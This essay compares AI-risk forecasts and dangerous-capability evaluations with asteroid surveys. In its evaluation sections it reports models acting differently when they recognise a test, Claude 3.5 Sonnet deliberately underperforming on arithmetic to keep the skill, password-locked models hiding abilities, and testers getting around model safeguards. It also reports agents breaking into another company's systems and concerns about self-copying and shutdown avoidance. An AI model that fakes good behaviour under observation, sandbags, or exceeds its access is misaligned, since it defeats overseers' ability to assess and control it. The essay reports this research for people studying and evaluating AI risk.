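In September 2026 several scientists gave personal estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making its systems follow human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was not unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Others avoid percentages. The researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long campaigned against building superintelligence, thinks everyone will die if anyone builds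 it with present methods.

Ten percent comes up again and again, but it does not always describe the same event.

| Who, and when they answered | Event | By when | Median or personal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022: AI experts / superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% / 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023: worried / skeptical group | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% / 0.12% |
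| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026: slow / rapid progress | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% / 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | About 10% |

Hinton's estimate is a far stronger claim than the researchers' median, because it concerns a worse event and a close deadline. Other estimates use a lower threshold for catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if business continues as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

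### The argument that such numbers should not guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these figures. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) starts from the idea that a state that limits what people may do owes them a reason they could accept. If it restricts AI because of a probability, someone has to be able to explain where the probability came from.

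Most forecasters would start with a reference class, a set of past cases from which they estimate a probability. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

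A probability estimate could rest on a reliable theory instead of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor call asteroids an exception among existential risks because astronomers can estimate both how often large impacts happen and how large one must be to cause a global catastrophe. They argue that this is possible only because an impact is a purely physical event. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has equations for those. The essay slightly overstates how well asteroid risk can be estimated, since astronomers know the rate of impacts much better than the harm one would do.

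Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster must rely on a personal guess. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates so close to zero that they look like zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that these positions differ by a factor of at least 100.

People often trust forecasters with good track records. This works for elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why it fails for rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of everything. Another knows it too, but never gives a number below 1 percent, so a one-in-a-million event comes out as 1 in 100. The second forecaster exaggerates some dangers ten-thousandfold, yet differs from the first on only about one question in a hundred and loses very little on each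 of those. Telling them apart by their scores with 95 percent confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The opposite mistake is easy to detect. Under the first rule, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure of the true figure has a reason to err on the high side.

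Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are also too high because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' finding about respondents who had hardly thought about the subject only partly answers this concern, because those respondents are AI researchers too. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that the people who want to restrict AI are the ones relying on the numbers and so carry the burden of proof.

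Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to this claim about restrictions. Someone who believes that nobody can estimate the risk has little basis for saying that a policy would raise it. This objection seems right, at least until Narayanan and Kapoor supply the separate argument they promise for a later essay.

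### The case for using them anyway

Molly Hickman, who had worked on the 2023 collaboration before moving to the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that the alternative to a number is a vaguer claim about the same thing. Different readers take a word such as "negligible" to mean very different odds. She also thought forecasts were useful because they can change. Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 percent chance on 15 December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine, 45 percent on 28 January 2022 and 70 percent on 11 February. Newspapers were still printing confident predictions in both directions when Russia invaded on 24 February.

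Hickman gives the example of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. She imagines a skeptic who gives such an attack a 1 percent chance and existential catastrophe a one in a million chance, but who would raise the second estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. A worried person who already expects the attack would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 10 to 10.2 percent. The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent, because someone who sees a 1 percent chance of moving to one in a thousand must already be at one in 100,000 or higher, ten times the stated figure. In a way, the slip supports her use of numbers, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if she had used words like "negligible" and "more worried".

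The Ukraine forecast is a weaker reply to Narayanan and Kapoor than it seems, because wars are common enough to provide a reference class and the result was clear within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that sort, including forecasts of AI's economic effects and test results. Hickman argues more convincingly that a policymaker needs a list of the events that would come before a catastrophe more than its exact chance, and forecasters produce such lists when they have to say what would change their minds.

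### Whether evidence will bring the estimates together

Disagreement would matter less if time were going to end it. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), an essay on a web forum, argues that time ends it for asteroids and does not for AI. Its reasoning uses Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds a person gives to one theory against another:

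new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the first theory is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the second is true)

Suppose one astronomer thinks an asteroid is fairly likely to hit the Earth and another nearly rules it out. New images then show that all its possible paths miss the Earth. An asteroid on a collision course would almost never produce such images, so both astronomers end up with an estimate near zero, whatever they thought before.

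Suppose theory A puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year, and theory B puts it at zero. Anna is 90 percent confident in A, and Ben is 10 percent confident in it. A year without a catastrophe is 99 percent likely under A and certain under B, so each one lowers the odds of A by only 1 percent. After ten such years, Anna is still 89 percent confident in A and Ben is 9 percent confident. After a hundred, Anna is 77 percent confident.

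The essay also claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh people's starting beliefs. With these numbers that is wrong, because Anna's confidence would fall below one in a thousand. The claim holds only if, under theory A, the danger begins once AI passes some level it has not yet reached. Both theories then predict the same safe years before that point, so those years don't help anyone choose between them. Some people who fear superintelligence do hold a theory of this kind, so the difficulty is real, but it comes from the content of that theory and not from the lack of a precedent.

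The essay's two characters are simplified versions of real thinkers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die anyway. Yudkowsky answered with a parable about people who welcome an incoming asteroid in the hope of eternal life. The essay adds that the same event can move people's estimates in opposite directions. If an AI company's new model finds many unknown security flaws in software, someone who thinks as Yudkowsky does sees capabilities advancing faster than control and raises their estimate of the chance of doom. Someone on the other side sees a warning that will prompt governments to act in time and lowers theirs.

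These two readings disagree about something people can check, so they are closer than they look. Within a year or two, people will see whether governments have reacted strongly to the security flaws, and that second observation should pull at least one of the estimates back. The essay proposes a similar remedy, which is for rival camps to agree beforehand on an event that must come before a catastrophe, and on which way each would revise its estimate if that event happened. The event it suggests is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power on its own.

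Participants in the 2023 collaboration had already looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said they would worry more if this happened, and the worried group said they would worry less if it did not. Yet the institute expected one of its best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups' estimates. That figure is an average over all possible answers, and an answer that skeptics consider very unlikely could change their estimates much more.

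People do respond to evidence about what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when the institute repeated some of its questions in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Their views of AI's capabilities seem to be moving together, but no published comparison has yet shown the same for their views of how deadly it is. The newest LEAP figures on catastrophe predate July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so they cannot show how forecasters reacted to the break-in.

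Evidence can't settle all of the disagreement, because some of it is about what counts as a catastrophe. An asteroid hits or misses on a known day. Philosophers often define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no observer could confirm that a loss was permanent, since recovery might always come later. The LEAP question is defined by deaths within five years, which avoids this problem but excludes a future in which everybody lives and machines are in charge.

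### A risk that depends on choices

An asteroid's path stays the same whatever people believe, until someone sends a spacecraft to change it. AI risk exists only because people build AI, and a widely believed forecast may change what they build.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that probabilities of AI doom are useless for policy. To decide whether a measure is worth taking, a government has to compare what happens with it and without it. For asteroids, the risk without defenses is the background rate of impacts. That rate has to leave out our ability to deflect asteroids, because assuming we will always succeed would put the risk at zero and make defenses look unnecessary. AI has no such background rate, because without human action there would be no AI. One could instead imagine AI getting more capable while nobody works on safety, but companies already work on making their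 products controllable because customers want products that do as they are told. There is therefore no natural line between business as usual and protection.

Forecasters can estimate what would happen under a stated policy, and some studies ask them to. In the 272-expert study, the estimates put 18 of the 24 risks above a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, and 5 above it if governments and companies took practical precautions. The size of that drop is also an expert judgment, so someone who distrusts the business-as-usual estimates has no reason to trust it. But it concerns the effect of precautions, which governments can decide whether to take.

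Human choices also make an AI forecast difficult to check afterwards. If governments act because of a high estimate and no catastrophe follows, the estimate may still have been right. The LEAP experts disagreed about this effect. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, so they were partly forecasting what legislatures would do. How well society would respond was also one of the main disagreements between the two groups in 2023. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous the technology is and still give very different chances of catastrophe.

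### Whether a government needs a firm number

The 1992 Spaceguard scientists put the chance of an impact that would kill a quarter of humanity at 1 in 500,000 a year, or about 0.015 percent over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration gave AI a 0.12 percent chance of causing something at least as bad over the same years, which is eight times the asteroid figure. The worried group's estimate was more than 1,000 times the asteroid figure. If governments acted only on the size of a risk, AI would have had the larger program long ago, even on the skeptics' estimate. But anyone could follow how the astronomers reached their much smaller number.

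How firm a number has to be depends on what one wants to do with it. Call the chance of catastrophe p, the share of that risk a measure would remove f, and the damage a catastrophe would do B. A measure that costs C is worth taking if

p > C ÷ (f × B)

Suppose the right-hand side comes to 0.01 percent for a program of testing AI models. Every median in the table above is higher than that, so the decision is the same whether the skeptics or the worried group are right. Now suppose it comes to 5 percent for a ban on more capable models. Then the worried group should support the ban and the superforecasters should oppose it, so the decision depends on the quality of the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor reach roughly the same position by a different route. They object to using probabilities to justify costly restrictions, but they accept measures that make sense across the whole range of estimates.

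The original search for asteroids was cheap, so a rough guess at the number of deaths was enough to justify it. Telescopes also don't restrict anyone's freedom, whereas much of what people propose for AI would stop somebody from building or selling something. A government can still act without an agreed probability. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's newest models. At that time, expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe still differed by a factor of 100 or more.

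People who agree on the chance of a catastrophe may still disagree about the remedy. In the AI Impacts survey with the 10 percent median, 34 percent of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, 34 percent said faster, and 29 percent chose the current speed. But 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety. In a newer survey, covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the contrast is weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds since 2024.

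## Finding the hazard: asteroid surveys and AI evaluations

The risk from large asteroids came from the ones nobody had found, so the obvious remedy was to find them and list their orbits. AI has no such list, but companies, governments and nonprofit groups do test AI models for dangerous abilities, and those tests are the closest equivalent to asteroid surveys.

### How a survey works

Astronomers photograph the same patch of sky several times in one night. The stars keep their places relative to one another, while an asteroid shifts a little between pictures. According to Landis and colleagues, the Pan-STARRS telescopes in Hawaii usually take four 45-second exposures 20 minutes apart, and the ATLAS telescopes return to the same place after about an hour. One dot could be a camera fault or a glint from a satellite, but four dots spaced evenly along a line are almost certainly one object.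 Software does most of the matching. In 2010 the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona still had a person look through the images as well, because a human could spot faint moving objects that the programs missed, according to the National Research Council.

Every telescope has a limited number of dark hours, and its operators have to decide how to use them. *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, a plan written for NASA in 1995 by Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues, describes the trade-off. Short exposures let a telescope cover the whole sky but show only nearby or large asteroids, while long exposures reveal fainter and more distant ones in a smaller area.

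One night's observations are not enough to calculate an orbit, so other observers have to find the object again before it moves out of reach. Astronomers photographed Apollo, the first asteroid they recognized as crossing the Earth's orbit, in 1932, then lost it until 1973. Today observers send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which compares them with every object in its records. By the end of 2008 those records held 59 million observations of more than 435,000 bodies, most of them nowhere near the Earth. If an object seems to be new and might come near the Earth, the center posts it on a public web page within minutes, and professionals and amateurs around the world look for it. Software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then projects the orbits 100 years ahead and lists any possible impacts.

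Ground telescopes cannot look close to the Sun, and they often detect smaller objects late. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) gives two examples. Astronomers discovered 2019 OK, which was 60 to 130 meters wide, on the day it passed well inside the Moon's orbit in July 2019. They found 2020 LD, which may have been as wide as 200 meters, only after it had passed Earth.

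### Counting what nobody has seen

Astronomers say that they have found about 95 percent of the largest near-Earth asteroids. To say so, they need to know how many there are, including the ones they haven't found. Biologists have the same problem with fish in a lake, and they solve it by catching some, marking them, letting them go, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. An asteroid in the catalogue is already marked. If telescopes pick up 100 large asteroids this year and 95 of them were known before, then astronomers have probably found about 95 percent of them all:

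share found ≈ known objects seen this year ÷ all objects seen this year

total population ≈ number in the catalogue ÷ share found

If 95 of 100 objects detected by a survey are already in a catalogue of 950, the estimated population is 1,000, which leaves 50 still to find. Chance alone makes this estimate rough, because 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 89 to 98 percent.

A more serious problem is that the method assumes unknown asteroids are as easy to see as known ones, when many are unknown because they are hard to see. Suppose there are 1,000 large asteroids. Of these, 800 have orbits that make them easy to see, and astronomers know them all. The other 200 are hard to see because they are dark or spend most of their time near the Sun in the sky, and astronomers know only 100 of them. The true share found is 90 percent. This year telescopes pick up 400 of the easy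 ones and 10 of the hard ones, five of which were already known. Of the 410 asteroids seen, 405 were already known, so the formula gives 99 percent.

Astronomers correct for this with simulations. NASA's 2003 team simulated a population of asteroids with realistic orbits and ran it through a model of each search system, allowing for clouds, moonlight and the crowded background of the Milky Way. Such simulations show what fraction of each type of asteroid a telescope should detect, which lets astronomers estimate the real population from the number they find. The estimate still depends on assumptions about rarely seen orbits. In 2009, when the search for large asteroids was nearly finished, astronomers found an object 2 to 3 kilometers wide orbiting the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets.

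Size is uncertain too, because a telescope measures brightness. Brightness depends on the share of sunlight the surface reflects multiplied by the square of the diameter, so a small pale asteroid can look like a large dark one. Astronomers long assumed that near-Earth asteroids reflect 11 percent of the light on average. Later work raised this to 14 percent, which lowered the estimated diameter of a typical object by about 11 percent and moved some objects below the 1-kilometer threshold. Survey completeness is therefore an estimate that rests on several assumptions, but they all concern physical properties that astronomers keep testing with better telescopes.

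### The network nobody built

In 1992 observers were finding only a few Earth-crossing asteroids a month, and Morrison estimated that a nearly complete survey of the large ones would take more than a century at that rate. His group designed a survey using six new telescopes, with mirrors 2 to 3 meters across, in both hemispheres. The telescopes would cover 6,000 square degrees a month, about a seventh of the sky, and record objects roughly two million times fainter than the naked eye can see. They would find up to a thousand asteroids a month, most of them small, and in 25 years would find 91 percent of the potentially hazardous ones larger than 1 kilometer.

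NASA's cost chapter in the same report estimates that each telescope with its building would cost $6 million, its light detectors $1 million, and its computers $1 million. Six equipped telescopes would cost $48 million, and a coordinating center would add $2 million. Each site would need 11 staff, and the network would cost about $10 million a year to run, bringing the total for the 25-year search to about $300 million. NASA planned to pay for two of the telescopes and the center, and to leave the rest to other countries. Its proposed share was $47 million over eight years.

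Nobody built the 1992 network. In the mid-1990s NASA was spending about $1 million a year on searches, and astronomers had found about 7 percent of the large objects. Shoemaker and colleagues calculated that at this budget astronomers would have found 25 percent in ten years and 90 percent around the middle of the twenty-first century. They proposed a plan that was cheaper than the 1992 network, at $24 million over five years and $3.5 million a year after that. It cost less because electronic detectors developed for the US Air Force recorded nearly all the light that reached them, so smaller telescopes could do the work. The plan would find 60 to 70 percent of the large objects by the end of 2006 and more than 90 percent within another five years.

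NASA met its 1998 goal for the large objects at the end of 2010, two years late but almost exactly when the 1995 plan had forecast. It used refitted telescopes, and the most productive at first were two 1-meter telescopes in New Mexico, of a type built to track satellites. Those two made more than half of all discoveries of near-Earth objects between 1998 and 2004.

NASA spent little on the search. The inspector general's earlier audit, in 2014, found that the program had a budget of $4 million in 2009. If NASA spent that much in each of the 12 years from 1998, its total was less than $50 million, about the price of the 1992 hardware alone. The full cost was higher, because the Air Force had already paid for the telescopes and detectors. NASA's low cost was partly luck, since the Air Force had its own reason to develop the instrument and the objects that mattered most were also the easiest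 to see.

### Smaller asteroids and a missed deadline

With the first goal in sight, NASA asked a team in 2002 whether it should go on to search for smaller objects. The team compared ground-based telescopes, with mirrors from 1 to 8 meters, and space telescopes, including one that would follow Venus around the Sun. It concluded that several of these systems could find 90 percent of potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 meters in 7 to 20 years, for $236 million to $397 million. This would reduce expected casualties from about 300 a year to fewer than 30. The team thought money was the main limit, since existing technology could already search many times faster.

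Congress set the 140-meter goal and its 2020 deadline in a 2005 law. Five years later, the National Research Council reported that the administration had not asked for new funding, Congress had not approved any, and little had happened.

The search budget later grew to $40 million in 2014 and was $41 million in 2025. The share of objects found rose from 24 percent in September 2014 to 45 percent in April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. At that pace, about 2 percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90 percent in about 2048, but progress would probably slow because the remaining objects are harder to find.

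NASA's answer is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope with a mirror only half a meter wide that detects heat. Sunlight warms an asteroid, and the asteroid gives off infrared light whether its surface is pale or dark, so the telescope can find dark asteroids more easily and estimate sizes more accurately. It will work from a point between the Earth and the Sun and look within 45 degrees of the Sun, where ground telescopes see badly. *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む* (2026), a report from the Japanese space news site sorae, explains that the asteroids most likely to hit the Earth have orbits like the Earth's own and tend to appear in that part of the sky.

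Getting the mission funded took years. An earlier version lost a NASA competition for science missions in 2015. The inspector general found that planetary defense does badly in such contests because many scientists prefer exploration missions to ones that provide a public service. For the 2023 budget year, the project needed $174 million and received $90 million. Its managers put off work on the spacecraft and renegotiated contracts, which added $136 million to the cost. The whole mission is put at $1.6 billion, and NASA's lower figure of $1.2 billion covers only development, not early design work or operations.

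The project has gone better since then. Managers told a House hearing in 2025 that it was ahead of schedule, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*. The 6-meter sunshade, which keeps the telescope cold and carries its solar cells, reached the spacecraft's builder early, in May 2026, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*. NASA now plans to launch no earlier than September 2027 and has committed to launching by June 2028. The mission must find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous objects over 140 meters within five years of operation, and its managers hope to find 90 percent within 12.

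| Goal | Date set | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% of hazardous objects over 1 km, with six new telescopes | 1992 (proposal) | About 25 years | Nobody built the network |
| 90% of objects 1 km or larger | 1998 | 2008 | Met at the end of 2010 |
| 90% of objects 140 m or larger | 2005 | 2020 | 45% in April 2025 |
| 90% of hazardous objects over 140 m, with NEO Surveyor | 2022 | 12 years after the survey starts | About 2040 if the launch goes to plan |

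The search will therefore meet its 140-meter goal about 20 years late, but everyone involved has always been able to tell how late it was. Each year, Congress can compare the percentage of these asteroids found with the percentage it asked for and decide whether to pay for a faster search.

### What a search for dangerous AI would need

Producing such a percentage for AI would require a population to count, an instrument that detects the danger, and a way to estimate what the instrument missed.

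Frontier AI models are fairly easy to count, because training one takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it. Epoch AI, a research group that follows the industry, had counted just over 30 models by mid-2025 that had each taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the level at which European Union law presumes a model to pose a systemic risk. But while an asteroid's size and path are enough to predict what it will do, the harm from a model also depends on who uses it and what they connect it to. The same model can answer school questions on one website and, with access to a computer and a few hundred copies of itself, look for security flaws on another. Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it.

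Astronomers measure an asteroid's brightness because it roughly tracks size. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for AI. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure and predicts general ability fairly well, but it does not show whether a model can help someone make a virus, so testers measure that kind of ability directly.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. For biological weapons, testers may ask the model questions that only an experienced virologist could answer, or have novices plan an experiment with and without its help. For hacking, they give it a simulated network and see how far it can break in. For loss of control, they check whether it can carry out long projects unaided, or could rent computers and copy itself onto them. The large AI companies have policies that call for extra precautions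 when a model gets particular results. In May 2025 Anthropic had not shown that its model Claude Opus 4 would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but it applied stricter security to the model because it could no longer rule this out.

The companies run most of these tests themselves. Nonprofit groups such as METR and Apollo Research run others, usually at a company's invitation, and two governments have institutes that test AI. In April 2023 the UK announced £100 million, then about $125 million, to start what is now the AI Security Institute. That was about three times the 2025 budget of NASA's asteroid search program. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. The United States was spending at least four times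 as much on looking for asteroids as on its government center for testing AI.

NASA can point a telescope wherever it likes, but the institutes rely largely on companies for access, and a larger budget would not by itself get them an unreleased model to test. Even with this limit, the UK institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined, though the newer ones took much longer to defeat.

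### Estimating what the tests missed

If a telescope photographs a patch of sky on a clear night and detects nothing, astronomers can say that the patch contained nothing above a known brightness. But when an AI model fails a test, the tester knows only that it failed with those instructions and tools, after that amount of effort. Someone else may get the model to do more next month with a better prompt.

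Researchers have tried to measure this gap by hiding an ability on purpose and seeing whether testers could bring it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then retrained them without using the password. A few good examples of the task were often enough to recover the full ability. This is encouraging because it means a tester who is allowed to retrain a model can find abilities that ordinary questions miss. But the researchers knew which ability they had hidden, and a tester needs some idea of the task before collecting examples of it.

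The fish-in-a-lake method might work for AI in a limited way. Suppose two teams separately look for ways to get a model to give dangerous advice. Each finds 20, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of what the first had found, so its 20 are probably about half of the total, which would be 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain. Software engineers have used this reasoning to estimate how many bugs are left in a program.

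This method's weakness with asteroids is worse with AI models. If both teams go to the same conferences and try the same tricks, their findings will overlap a great deal and they will conclude that they have found nearly everything. Astronomers can correct for hard-to-see asteroids by simulating orbits they understand, but nobody can simulate every way to misuse a model. The method could still be useful for one model and one kind of attack, where the question is at least well defined, and it would give a regulator an estimate to debate.

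### Tests at their ceiling

METR's best-known measurement is an example of an instrument too weak for what it measures. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the human working time needed for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

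By May 2026 at least one model had reached a time horizon of 16 hours, and METR announced that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks. To find the horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks long enough for the model to fail often. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, testers can tell that its horizon is long but can't measure it.

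Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive because a person has to do each one to establish how long it takes. If 100 tasks take a skilled engineer a month each, at 160 hours and $100 an hour, a single human attempt at each costs $1.6 million. That is affordable, but the work also takes time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows from 16 hours to 160 in less than two years, so a new set of tasks may be nearly too easy to measure the best models soon after the testers finish it.

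Telescopes miss the smallest and faintest asteroids, which do the least damage, so even the poor surveys of the 1990s dealt with the worst of the danger first. By contrast, AI tests are most informative about weak models and least informative about the most capable ones, which are the ones people worry about.

### Models that recognize a test

Unlike an asteroid, a language model can sometimes tell when it is being observed for a test rather than put to ordinary use, and it may behave differently as a result. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and conversations came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human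 comparison group.

There is some evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognize a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model remarked in about 13 percent of one set of conversations that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal activity they associated with this suspicion, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. A company might therefore release a model based on good behavior that appeared only because the model recognized the test.

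Faking is mainly a problem for tests of behavior, such as whether a model lies or tries to avoid its supervisors. It is harder for a model to fake an ability it lacks. But a model could hide an ability it has, and Apollo Research produced a small example of this in 2024. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet documents stating that any model scoring above 50 percent on arithmetic would have that skill removed, and the model did worse on arithmetic than it had without the documents. The setting was artificial, and the researchers had more or less given the model a reason to do badly. Still, the result shows that a low score is weaker evidence that a model is safe than an empty survey photograph is that no asteroid is there.

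Testers can make deception harder by copying their tests from real use, looking at a model's internal workings as Anthropic did, or retraining the model to do its best. But none of these methods measures how much deception remains.

### Models in use before release

Most evaluations take place shortly before a company releases a model. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this is too late. By then the company may have spent months using the model to write code and do research, and during that time thieves could have stolen it or an employee could have misused it. Loss of control is a particular concern during internal use, since the model may have access to the company's computers and to the work on its successor.

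METR proposed that companies test models during training and before using them heavily inside the company, and that they tell outsiders what they expect to be able to build. This would be like asking for an asteroid's orbit in advance. It could work, because companies plan training runs long beforehand and can usually guess how capable a model will be. But outside testers who see only finished products cannot detect a model that the company has not mentioned, and the institutes have no equivalent of the telescopes in Hawaii that find unknown asteroids.

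### Rocks stay found

Astronomers can more or less finish a survey because the population of near-Earth asteroids changes slowly, with new ones drifting in from farther out over hundreds of thousands to millions of years. The National Research Council recommended never stopping the search entirely, mainly to catch objects still missing. But astronomers don't need to find the same asteroid twice, because an orbit calculated in 2005 is still good with an occasional check.

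An evaluation goes out of date. It describes one version of a model with one set of tools, and the company may replace both within months. The difference shows up in simple arithmetic. Suppose testers find half of all unknown dangers each year, and call the number of new ones that appear each year r. If r is zero, as it nearly is for asteroids, the unknown dangers fall from 100 to 50 to 25 and go on shrinking. If r is 30, they fall only until the testers find as many as people create, which happens at 60:

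unknown dangers in the long run = r ÷ share found each year = 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60

Testers who keep working at the same rate will never get below that level. If r grows every year because more companies build more capable systems, the number of unknown dangers grows too, however good the testers are. An AI search would therefore need to be a permanent service with a budget that keeps up with the industry, more like food inspection than Spaceguard. The $10 million that Congress allowed for the American institute was a start on such a service, but we can't expect it to pay for a completed catalogue.

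In another respect, it helps that people make the hazard. Astronomers had to build telescopes because no one could tell them where the asteroids were. Each AI company already knows which models it has trained, what it has connected them to, and how they did on its own tests. A government could learn most of this by requiring companies to report it, which would cost far less than NEO Surveyor. The company could also hold back a model that did badly, an option astronomers don't have with an asteroid. But the search would then depend on companies reporting results that might delay their own products.

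## Who gains from the hazard: asteroids and the AI industry

An astronomer who finds a dangerous asteroid loses nothing by reporting it, unlike an AI company with a bad test result. This difference affects who pays for research, who opposes it and how much outsiders trust the results.

People can have a stake in a danger in three ways. They may profit from its cause, as a factory owner profits from work that pollutes a river. They may profit from the remedy, as a maker of water filters does. Or they may lose out if others believe in the danger, as a downstream homeowner trying to sell might. A stake doesn't make a person's claims false, but it is a reason to have someone without a stake check them.

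### Astronomers, weapons scientists and the 4-meter asteroid

No industry opposed the search for asteroids, so what opposition there was came from scientists with other concerns. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, recalls that Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's exploration of the solar system, thought the search competed with the basic research he favored. NASA reportedly had $1.5 million to offer for asteroid searches in 1992, but less than $500,000 was left when it allocated the money the next year. The astronomer Carl Sagan feared that a madman might steer an asteroid towards the Earth, and mused that scientists shouldn't look for asteroids.

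Some groups did stand to gain from the remedy. Astronomers wanted telescopes, and the American nuclear weapons laboratories wanted new work after the Cold War. In 1990 a committee of Congress directed NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting or destroying them. Morrison chaired the group on finding them, which proposed the Spaceguard survey. NASA held the workshop on interception at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, on 14–16 January 1992, according to the official *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop*. This was less than three weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved.

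Many of the participants came from the weapons laboratories, and some had worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down enemy missiles. The most eminent was Edward Teller, who had played a leading part in inventing the hydrogen bomb. Morrison (2003) remembers that the meeting opened with a report by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, who claimed that any asteroid more than 4 meters wide would get through the atmosphere and explode on hitting the ground. Wood thought this happened about once a year, and that such impacts killed hundreds of people and did $60 million of damage in an average year.

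Wood was about right on how often these objects arrive, but they break up high in the atmosphere, and nobody had observed the hundreds of deaths they were supposed to cause. Morrison wondered whether it was a coincidence that Wood's asteroids were about the size of an intercontinental missile.

The size mattered because it determined what a government should buy. Astronomers can rarely spot a 4-meter asteroid until just before it arrives, so protection against Wood's asteroids would require interceptors waiting on launch pads, much like a missile defense. They can find a 1-kilometer asteroid decades ahead, so protection against those would start with telescopes. Each group's account of the hazard supported buying the equipment that group knew how to build. The physics of small rocks in the atmosphere showed that the astronomers were right, which no one could have inferred from what each group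 stood to gain.

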